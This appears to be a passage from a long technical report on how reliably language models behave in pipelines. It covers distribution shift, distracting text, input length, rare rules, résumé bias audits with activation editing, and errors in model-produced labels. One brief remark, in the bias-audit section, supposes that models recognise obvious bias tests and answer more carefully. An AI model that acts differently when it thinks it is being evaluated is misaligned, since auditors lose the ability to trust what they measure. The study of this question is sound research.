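| | Random sets | Different time | Different user group | Different location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Δ-score | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
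| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Lost to the oracle | – | 44% | 87% | 88% |
| Beat the oracle | – | 37% | 2% | 1% |
| Tied | – | 16% | 9% | 9% |

The loss rate averages 73%, which the abstract calls a large performance drop. But a loss rate doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, since two equally good models that never tied would each lose half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the oracle won 52% of the comparisons across time, a slight edge that tended to grow as the gap between the training and test dates widened.

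The results for user groups and locations are far more lopsided than those for time periods, and the size of the measured shift doesn't explain the difference. By MAUVE, user groups differ less than time periods do, yet the loss rate is twice as high. The MAUVE between prompts from Tokyo and California was 0.54, the same as the average across time, but models trained on the Tokyo prompts and tested on the California prompts lost 77% of comparisons.

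Differences between the oracles probably explain part of this. In the comparisons across time, the oracle's training data also covers the earlier months, so the two models learned from similar material. For user groups and locations, the training sets come from entirely different people or places. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users sent many variations on a single template, so some oracles may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. If so, a loss rate of 88% partly reflects that the oracle had already seen almost the same requests. The study doesn't report loss rates for random sets, so the table omits them, and we can't tell how often a model would lose to an oracle without any shift.

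The study is most relevant to a company that trains a small model on last year's requests and keeps using it. The 14B model lost about as often as the 7B one, but much larger models might behave differently. The study also used no fixed prompt, because each user's prompt is the whole input.

### Irrelevant content

An email thread contains a lot of text that the pipeline should ignore. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant text by putting about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of exam and trivia questions (tokens are the word fragments that models read). Average accuracy barely changed. GPT-5.5's changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four question sets.

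Individual questions changed more. Let sᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly on its own and tᵢ its average chance when nonsense comes first. The paper defines instability over N questions as

INS = (1/N) · Σ |tᵢ − sᵢ|.

GPT-5.5's average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.9 points. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, it fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the question set. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, although its average fell by only 3. These figures come from 20 answers per question in each condition, minus the change expected from repeated sampling alone, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these drops.

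Unclear questions don't seem to be the cause either. Three judge models flagged questions as ambiguous or underspecified, but the flags did not predict which questions would be affected. If unclear questions were the cause, the same ones should have affected several models. Instead, the affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on the exam questions. These look like generalisation failures, and a developer can't identify the vulnerable inputs by reading them or by testing a different model.

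Most of those models ran without step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4.1 reasoned first, its loss on the worst-affected tenth of the exam questions fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable with a little reasoning, but it still did worse on some questions at the highest reasoning setting, often because it solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Irrelevant text does more damage when it looks plausible than when it is nonsense. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a "red herring", a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed for the solution. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times, with and without a request to explain the answer. The red herring lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 points (roughly 7 to 18, judging by the standard error), from a starting point of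 58.7%. Thirty-seven models did worse, and the other improved by only 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the loss caused by the red herring. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that can't reason. The models also rated the problems as easier when the red herring was present.

The typical red herring was only 37 words long, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also points to content. Accuracy fell as distracting text became more similar to the question, and the models reasoned more about that text, apparently because they wrongly treated it as useful. Musk's name in the body of an email is this kind of distraction because it resembles the information the model was prompted to provide.

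The passages in the economics problems were irrelevant to the solution, but they may not have seemed irrelevant to a reader. Exam candidates often assume that every detail is there for a reason, and some might reasonably try to use the passages. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data and reports no results from human solvers. By the criterion proposed earlier, we would need competent economists to agree on the answers before calling these errors generalisation failures.

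### Document length

A long document usually has more text to search and more passages that resemble the answer, so lower accuracy on long documents doesn't show that length itself is the cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems, put the necessary facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find them.

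Input length alone can lower a model's accuracy. When filler extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space. It fell even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that the only remaining change was the greater distance between the facts and the question.

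The harm varies by model and task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 point on exam questions, and nothing when it only had to add three numbers from a list. Gemini gained 6 points on school mathematics. Blank space is an unusual input, which may explain some of the loss. These models are all old, and newer ones may cope better. *The Illusion of Robustness* found that the harm on GPT-5.4's worst-affected questions kept growing as the nonsense grew from 10 tokens to 10,000, while for GPT-5.5 it stopped growing after about 100 tokens.

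Long irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of *Reasoning Shift* (2026). That paper placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before a problem and compared the results with those for the problem alone. Similar-looking distractors also lowered accuracy, but they made models reason for longer. A developer therefore can't rely on the length of a model's reasoning to show whether the surrounding text misled it.

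### Several items at once

The course-review pipeline described earlier has a step that merges complaints with the same meaning, which requires the model to compare several complaints. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models on similar tasks, such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had handled correctly one at a time, so that any failure would come from handling them together.

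Accuracy declined gradually as the lists grew to about 100 items, then collapsed. No model got more than 40% of the totals right with 1,000 items or more, and all were below 20% with 2,000. To test whether length was responsible, the researchers added irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the average length of an item, but the success rate hardly changed. When they held the number of items fixed, prompt length barely correlated with success. This is good evidence that the number of items matters more than the amount of text, although the filler was labeled as irrelevant, which made it easy to ignore.

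An error rate of just one in a thousand per item is enough to produce something like the reported decline, because an exact total generally requires every item to be right. If a model judges each item correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, it gets every item right 90% of the time for a list of 100 items, 37% for 1,000 and 14% for 2,000. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a count, so the success rate for totals would be slightly higher.

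But some models did much worse than that on individual items. When the researchers asked for an answer to each item as well as the total, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 mistakes on individual items in the runs where it made any, compared with between 5 and 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly 30% of outputs for 2,000 items were also in a format the program couldn't read. The models rarely gave any warning. The output left out some items in 171 runs, and the model suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of them.

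### Rules that few inputs trigger

Many prompts contain a rule for something that seldom happens, such as marking an email as urgent if the writer threatens legal action. In a pipeline that makes a separate call for each email, the model keeps no record of earlier emails, so the rarity of these cases can't itself cause the model to neglect the rule. But it does give the developer few chances to notice mistakes, and the emails that trigger the rule may also be unusual in other ways.

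*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested rules that could not be guessed from the task. In one example, the model must classify any medical note containing the code word "saffron" as immediate, whatever the symptoms, and is given a note about minor sunburn that includes the word. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules 85% to 96% of the time, while the smallest model, with 0.4 billion, almost never did. When a rule required two code words to appear together, three of the larger models followed it 34% to 48% of the time in one answer format and 96% to 100% in another. The rules are unambiguous, so failures to follow them are generalisation failures by the earlier definitions.

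Real exceptions are harder to apply because they call for judgment. In *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), models read a conversation and a policy and list every rule that the conversation breaks. GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% after the researchers added exceptions and conditional rules.

The policies also grew from about 16 rules to about 29, and the longer list alone could explain GPT-5.5's fall. If its error rate per rule had stayed the same and its errors were independent, its score would have dropped to

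0.540^(28.7/16.1) ≈ 33%.

When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it, it scored slightly higher with the exceptions (51.5%) than without them (47.8%). Exceptions caused extra trouble for other models. Grok 4.3 fell from 52.7% to 19.3%, well below the roughly 32% expected from the longer list alone. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. The exceptions weren't rare in the test, so the study doesn't show whether rarity makes them harder to apply.

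*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on dilemmas from medicine, law, finance and national security, some of which involved recognised exceptions to professional rules. Across all the dilemmas, the models' recommendations scored 95.9% on average for agreement with professional standards. But when an exception is rare, even a low rate of wrongly applying it can cause trouble. Suppose a model misses 4% of the emails that meet an exception's conditions and wrongly applies the exception to 1% of the rest. If 50 emails in 10,000 meet the conditions, the model would correctly apply the exception to 48 of them and wrongly apply it to about 100 others, so about two-thirds of its uses of the exception would be wrong.

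Sometimes a model mishandles an unusual input because the rule for it is unclear. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) looked at programs that a model wrote under instructions such as "invalid input must raise an exception" (stop with an error). In every genuine departure from a written rule, the rule didn't make clear which inputs it covered. For instance, the model sometimes decided that two lists of different lengths were not invalid input, and its program returned "False" instead of an error. Repeated attempts split three to two on whether such lists were invalid. A developer who saw only the wrong result might conclude that the model had ignored a rare rule. Anyone testing a rare rule should therefore write some inputs that clearly trigger it and some that clearly don't, and ask other people to sort them before the model does.

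### High scores and remaining failures

Despite these failures, models can handle some new inputs. GPT-OSS solved all 570 of the new MultiArith problems, and the larger models usually followed even arbitrary rules about code words.

But a model with a perfect test score may still fail often enough to matter at scale. At 95% confidence, n successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 3/n. For the 570 problems, that is about 0.5%, or roughly 50 wrong answers in 10,000 similar problems. A developer who tests a pipeline on 100 emails without errors can't rule out a 3% failure rate, or 300 wrong outputs in 10,000. This calculation also assumes that later emails resemble the tested ones, which unusual emails by definition do not.

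A more capable model isn't necessarily more stable either. In the nonsense-word experiments, the version of Gemma 4 12B that Google trained to follow instructions scored 78.5% on exam questions, compared with 58.5% for the base version. But on the tenth of questions where the nonsense words lowered scores most, it lost 40.7 points, while the base version lost 24.5. A developer who switches to a better model will probably see fewer errors overall, but some emails that the old model handled correctly may now fail.

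## Bias audits of prompts that forbid discrimination

An employer that screens job applications with a model can write in the prompt that race and gender must not affect the decision. This rule implies that two applications identical except for the applicant's name should get the same answer. An invariance test can therefore check whether the model follows the rule without anyone having to decide who deserves an interview.

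### The paired audit

Economists developed this test for human employers. In a 2004 study, which Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

To audit a model, a researcher runs the same prompt on both versions of each résumé. Suppose the results for 200 résumés are as follows:

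| | White version accepted | White version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Black version accepted | 100 | 22 |
| Black version rejected | 8 | 70 |

The interview rate is 61% for Black candidates and 54% for White ones. With b as the number of résumés accepted only in the Black version and c as the number accepted only in the White version,

gap = (b − c) / n = (22 − 8) / 200 = 7 percentage points.

The 170 résumés that got the same decision twice don't affect the gap. The McNemar test asks whether the other 30 could easily have split 22 to 8 by chance:

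(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 13² / 30 ≈ 5.6.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the name probably made a difference.

The flip rate in this example is 15%, about twice the gap. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap, as they do in accuracy. Random variation between runs therefore doesn't create a gap on average, but the gap can be small even when many decisions change. Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 24,024 pairs, and the two versions got different decisions in 3,643 of them (15%). The gap was only 3 points because about 1,460 of those pairs differed in the opposite direction from the rest.

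### What company details did to the anti-bias rule

Earlier studies had found that adding a sentence forbidding discrimination removed these gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held in more realistic prompts. They added names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman to real information technology résumés, then had models answer "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview each candidate.

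Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest is a reminder that discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal. Another is to check for hidden assumptions, such as a needless requirement that might exclude protected groups. The other two are longer and forbid favouring either side, and one explicitly rules out "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups".

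In the simple setting, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added that the job was at Meta, named some locations, and pasted in a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The table shows the average gaps over the four instructions. A positive gap favours Black candidates.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt (points) | Interview rate, simple prompt | Race gap with Meta's details (points) | Interview rate with Meta's details |
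|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 95% | 2.1 | 80% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 86% | 10.3 | 53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 93% | 3.8 | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 87% | 11.6 | 40% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 84% | 8.9 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 80% | 8.4 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 75% | 6.6 | 59% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 12% is the highest average here. The gap for a single instruction reached 15 points. Meta's details produced a gap in favour of Black candidates in all 28 combinations of model and instruction. The combinations share the same résumés, but such a consistent result would still be very unlikely if the gaps were noise. The gender gaps were generally smaller and mostly favoured women.

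The lower interview rates probably explain only a small part of the increase in the gaps. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few résumés are close enough to rejection for a name to matter, so the simple prompt could have hidden a bias that was already there. If a name shifts every résumé's score by the same small amount, the gap is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the interview rate. The lower rates would then widen Mistral's gap from 1.9 points to about 4 and GPT-4o's from 1.1 to 1.5, but the observed gaps were 11.6 and 6.6.

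Asking for a brief explanation before the answer reduced the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% widened them again. With that instruction, the average race gap rose from about 2 points to 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 7 for Gemini. GPT-4o's race gap hardly changed, but its gender gap rose from 4 points to 8.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The paired colleges were in the same city and had broadly similar academic standing. With details about Meta in the prompt, all four open models favoured the graduates of Howard and Morehouse, by up to 7.6 points on average.

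Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' explanations. The researchers also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning before it answered, changed its decision with the candidate's identity, and again found no mention. In one example, the model gave two different recommendations for the same résumé, which describes a long career in military IT, and someone who read only one of the explanations would have no reason to object. The model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", citing the skills as transferable, but rejecting "Todd Baker", citing the military background as a drawback.

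### Editing the model's activations

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They first ran each model on invented decision scenarios from an earlier study, about people from two groups, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that separates the groups. They divided each component of this direction by how much that component normally varies, then scaled the result to length 1.

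Call this direction u, and let m be the midpoint between the two group averages along it. While the model reads a résumé, the program changes every activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − m) · u,

where v · u is the position of v along u. If the group averages lie at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 2.5, while everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. The program does this for race and gender at every layer and token.

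Edited models had average gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. These averages somewhat understate the bias, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Meta's details, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. The edit also removed most of the gap between colleges. Since the researchers had found the race direction without using any colleges, this is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to a college's prestige.

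Moving activations to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which moved them to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Equalizing interview rates can also raise or lower them overall. Before the edit, Mistral accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black ones, and afterwards it accepted about 33% of each. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% and 59% before the edit and 67% of each afterwards. The paper attributes such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why Gemma's rate rose above even the favoured group's earlier rate. An employer would have to check whether the edited model still chose suitable people. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers who use Claude or GPT through a provider's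 interface can't apply it.

Directions other than race and gender also affect hiring decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that moving activations along an "expertise" direction noticeably changed hiring rates in every model it tested.

### A failed rule or a competing instruction

These results could reflect a generalisation failure, in which the models follow the anti-bias rule in short, familiar prompts but fail to apply it in longer ones. They could also reflect a specification failure, in which the company text gave the models a second instruction that conflicted with the rule. Meta's page includes an executive's remark that the company needs "as many different voices as we can get on every team", and the prompt instructs the model to keep the culture in mind. A human recruiter might conclude that Meta wanted to hire more people from underrepresented groups,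 which would contradict the anti-bias rule.

Karvonen and Marks tested the second reading by deleting the diversity section of Meta's page. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini stayed about the same size. This is the most direct evidence against the competing-instruction reading, although the remaining text still contained phrases such as "Serve everyone" and "Promote economic opportunity". They also tried text from General Motors and Palantir, but these tests don't separate the two readings, because General Motors tells its staff to "Be Inclusive" and Palantir asks for "a wide range of backgrounds, perspectives, and lived experiences".

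The "top 10%" rule is more informative because it has nothing to do with diversity. Adding it widened the race gap for two of the three models, but those prompts still contained Meta's text, so the rule may have strengthened that text's effect.

The paper doesn't compare the two instructions that forbid favouring either side with the other two, but that comparison may be the most useful. If the models had treated the company text as a request to favour certain groups, the first pair should have worked better. With Meta's details, however, the race gap averaged 7.4 points over the seven models under each pair. A competent reader of a prompt that explicitly bans positive discrimination would have little doubt that a name shouldn't change the decision, so a generalisation failure is the better explanation, at least under those two instructions.

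The prompts mention "mid-level" IT roles but give no detailed job description, so for many of the résumés, competent recruiters could disagree about whether to interview the applicant. This ambiguity doesn't excuse the gap, but it probably widened it, as with the medical questions that gave no threshold for seeing a doctor. A fuller job description might reduce the bias even with the same anti-bias rule.

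Models may also recognise simple prompts as bias tests and answer more carefully. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) studied how measured gender bias changes when a prompt makes the purpose of the test more or less obvious. Company details could make a prompt look more like real work. But both settings included the anti-bias instruction, so neither hid the subject entirely. A control with neutral text of the same length, such as a description of Meta's offices, would have shown whether the content of the culture page mattered or whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

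### Audits that agree

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on the same résumé dataset without choosing in advance which biases to look for. One language model proposed features that might matter, and another edited the résumés to add or remove each one. The researchers then used McNemar tests with a strict correction for multiple testing to identify statistically significant effects, and counted only those that the models' explanations mostly did not cite. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, typically by 3 to 5 points. The researchers note that these gaps are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, and that their own models reasoned before answering, which had also reduced the gaps in the earlier study.

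They also found that, although explanations generally didn't mention race, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One of Grok's explanations describes a candidate as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". Explanations can therefore reveal what some models detected about a candidate, but neither mentioning race nor omitting it proves whether race affected the decision.

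Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on résumés paired with real job postings. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured White candidates or men. Some showed no clear gap, and the others favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3 points or women by 0.2 to 5.8. The prompt contained no rule against discrimination, so this audit measures the models' defaults rather than whether they follow a rule. The prompt also named the firm without describing its culture, which may be why the race gaps are smaller than in the tests that included Meta's details.

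One old model is weak evidence of a change between generations, but *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) provides further evidence. It compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that this training drove both the advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates. An employer who checks only for race and gender bias could therefore miss the group that the model treats worst.

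### An audit that found no bias

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, ranked and made yes/no decisions about job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, with names as the only signal of race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. For yes/no decisions on job candidates, the race gap was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval of less than half a point on either side.

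The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, so a tendency to accept nearly everyone can't explain this result. But the hiring test used only 12 profiles. The narrow interval suggests that names hardly ever changed a decision, which would happen if most of those profiles were clear cases. The prompts were also minimal and had no company details, much like the simple setting in which Karvonen and Marks found little bias too. The two studies don't contradict each other, and neither shows how these newer models would behave with a company's culture page in the prompt.

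Vohra and Ravikiran also show that an audit can miss bias if its test is too obvious. When they put four copies of one profile under different names in a single prompt, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also ranked copies equal when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show special care about race. When the candidates really differed, being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or gender. An employer who ranks applicants in one prompt should therefore shuffle their order.

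A model can also pass an audit because it screens candidates poorly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models appeared less biased mainly because their evaluations were unstable or carried little information. An audit should therefore include some clearly unqualified candidates to check that the model rejects them.

### Audits that found the opposite direction

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found an advantage for men in Singapore. They started with 100 anonymous résumés and signalled ethnicity and gender through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Across 18 models, résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men did best, and those with markers of Malay and Indian women tended to do worst.

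These markers carry more information than a name does. Men's résumés mention a robotics club or building computers, while women's mention baking, and a recruiter for a technical job might see the robotics club as relevant. That could explain some of the difference between men and women. Job relevance explains the ethnic differences less well, because when the résumés differed only in language, the version with the Chinese language marker still won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a language. The groups also differ from those in the American audits, and a model that has learned to avoid one familiar kind of discrimination may not avoid others.

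In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the men's versions estimates about 1% to 3% higher. But the wording also differed, with words such as "decisive" in men's résumés and "empathetic" in women's. In a smaller test that used the same descriptive words for both, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where these details had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

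Asking a model to "estimate a salary" also introduces an ambiguity that an interview decision doesn't have. The salary could mean what the candidate should earn or what the market would pay, and a model that has learned about the gender pay gap might reproduce it under the second meaning. The same model can therefore favour women for interviews and men for pay, and an audit of one output wouldn't detect the bias in the other.

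The choice of identity signal can change an audit's result, even for the same group and output. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same identity led to different conclusions about the size and direction of bias.

### Other instructions that only partly worked

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested whether models penalise job candidates who speak tentatively. In prompts without any company text, an anti-bias instruction reduced the difference in scores between confident and hedged answers by only about 10% on average. Also asking for reasoning brought the reduction to 22.5%, and further training of the models reduced the difference much more. Unlike race and gender, which have no proper place in a hiring decision, confidence might matter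 to an employer, so part of the difference could be legitimate.

In Tan and colleagues' Singapore study, asking for reasons slightly increased the average difference between groups, from about 6.5 to 7 points, though results for individual models were mixed.

An employer therefore has to audit the full prompt that it plans to use, including the company description and any rule about selectivity. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, with f as the flip rate, the audit needs roughly

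n = 7.84 · f / gap²

pairs of résumés. If names change 15% of decisions and the gap is 3 points, that is about 1,300 pairs. With the 200 résumés of the earlier example, the employer would probably miss it.

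## Replications of studies that use models to label text

Many pipelines label texts so that the labels can be counted, and nobody reads the labels one by one. A company might compare the share of complaints in emails from two regions, and a political scientist might compare how two parties talk about the economy. To check a model's labels for this kind of use, researchers can take a published study whose texts people have already labelled, relabel the texts with the model and rerun the analysis. If only the labels differ, any change in the conclusion must come from them.

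### Errors that depend on the input

Suppose that 30% of the emails from each of two groups are complaints. One group writes in standard English, and the model finds 90% of its complaints. The other writes in a dialect, and the model finds only 70%. In both groups, the model also mislabels 5% of the remaining emails as complaints. If θ is the true share of complaints, r the share of them that the model finds and f its false alarm rate,

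measured share = r · θ + f · (1 − θ),

which is the same formula as for a biased LLM judge. The results are

standard English: 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.05 · 0.7 = 30.5%

dialect: 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.05 · 0.7 = 24.5%.

The two groups complain equally often, but the model's labels show a gap of 6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails per group, that gap is three times its standard error, so it would count as statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003, below the usual 0.05 threshold). Yet the model's overall accuracy is 90.5%, which many researchers would accept.

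Collecting more emails makes the false gap more likely to reach statistical significance. The chance is about 16% with 100 emails per group, 85% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000.

If r and f were the same in both groups, the measured gap would be (r − f) times the true one, so the errors would tend to hide real differences. When r or f differs between groups, the errors can create a difference or reverse one. If 35% of the dialect emails were complaints, the model would report 27.75%, and the group that complains more would still appear to complain less. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores one group too high by δ/2 and an equally large group too low by δ/2. Its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

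In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records that might mention a bad reaction to a new antibiotic. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their analysis. A labeller that flipped 15% of labels at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the reactions among patients who took the drug and only 1% among the others. Its estimate was 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. A third, 93.8% accurate with roughly the opposite pattern, produced an estimate of 1.43. The two more accurate labellers therefore produced estimates further from the true effect than the random one did.

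In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small model with 7 billion parameters label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and it missed 55% of the remote ones. It usually caught postings that announced remote work near the top, but missed those that mentioned it once in a long description. The missed postings were about twice as long as the remote postings it caught and, among comparable jobs, paid about 8% more. Based on the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable on-site jobs, but the corrected figure was about 15%. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose the missed postings at random, two-thirds of this bias disappeared. A careful reader would probably have caught most of the missed postings, because the information was in the text, so the misses look like generalisation failures on long documents.

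The usual check, reading a sample of the texts that the model flagged, would not have found this problem. The model rarely flagged a posting wrongly. Of its apparent false alarms, 86% were remote jobs according to their text, and the employer had filled in the form incorrectly. In the email example, 89% of the flagged standard English emails and 86% of the flagged dialect emails are real complaints, a difference nobody would notice in a small sample. Reading the emails that the model did not flag would reveal more, since complaints make up 4% of those in standard English and 12% of those in dialect.

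Refusals can have a similar effect. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a paper on models that infer people's demographic group from their names, predicts that refusals will fall mostly on ambiguous names and on certain groups. A researcher who drops the refused names has a different sample, even if every remaining label is correct.

### Two published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel the texts from two published studies. One was a trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 young American pupils, in which human graders' scores for social studies essays implied an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The models' scores all implied a positive but smaller effect, from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not come closest to the human estimate. Random scoring errors could also shrink an effect measured in standard deviations, so the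 low estimates don't prove that the models were harsher on pupils who had taken the lessons.

The other study found that Russian state television was about 24 percentage points more likely to associate Russian officials with good economic news than with bad. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS 120B, which gave opposite results, labeled half of the news fragments differently.

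A few unusual inputs probably don't explain such widespread disagreement. A report can mention an official without crediting or blaming them, and the models may have disagreed about whether a mention was enough, which would be a specification failure. The crowd workers who produced the original labels may have had to guess too.

### Thirty-seven tasks and 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested the practice on a much larger scale. They first reviewed 93 papers on labelling with models. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and more than half of those 85 disregarded validation.

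They then replicated 37 labelling tasks, such as detecting humour, stance or political ideology, from 21 published studies. Eighteen models, from Llama with 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half the hypotheses grouped the texts by recorded facts, such as the author's gender, and the rest grouped them in other ways, such as by keyword or length.

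The researchers tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not, showed no significant difference where the human labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall error rate |
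|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The paper reports that the best models lead to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. This figure is an average that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. With GPT-4o, a field that tested only real effects would be wrong about 36% of the time, and one that tested only nonexistent ones about 26%. The smallest Llama model was barely better than random labels.

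The rate of wrong conclusions varied by task. With GPT-4o's labels, it was 2% for detecting humour and 49% for judging the political leaning of news articles. Some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the estimated effect was off by 41% on average.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two results are almost identical. The estimates from the two sets of labels differed significantly in only 61% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions. The other 39% may include many small shifts across the significance threshold.

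The human labels may also be wrong, as the employers' entries were in Farahat's data. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but many tasks had only one annotator per text, so no disagreement could show up.

This filtering also limits what the study can show about unclear categories. Once the disputed texts were removed, only five tasks with a known agreement score had less than perfect agreement. That is too little variation for a strong test of whether agreement among annotators predicts how often a model's labels lead to wrong conclusions. The study found that it did not, but by the criterion proposed earlier, this is only weak evidence that the models often failed on texts whose right label was clear.

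### What predicted the errors

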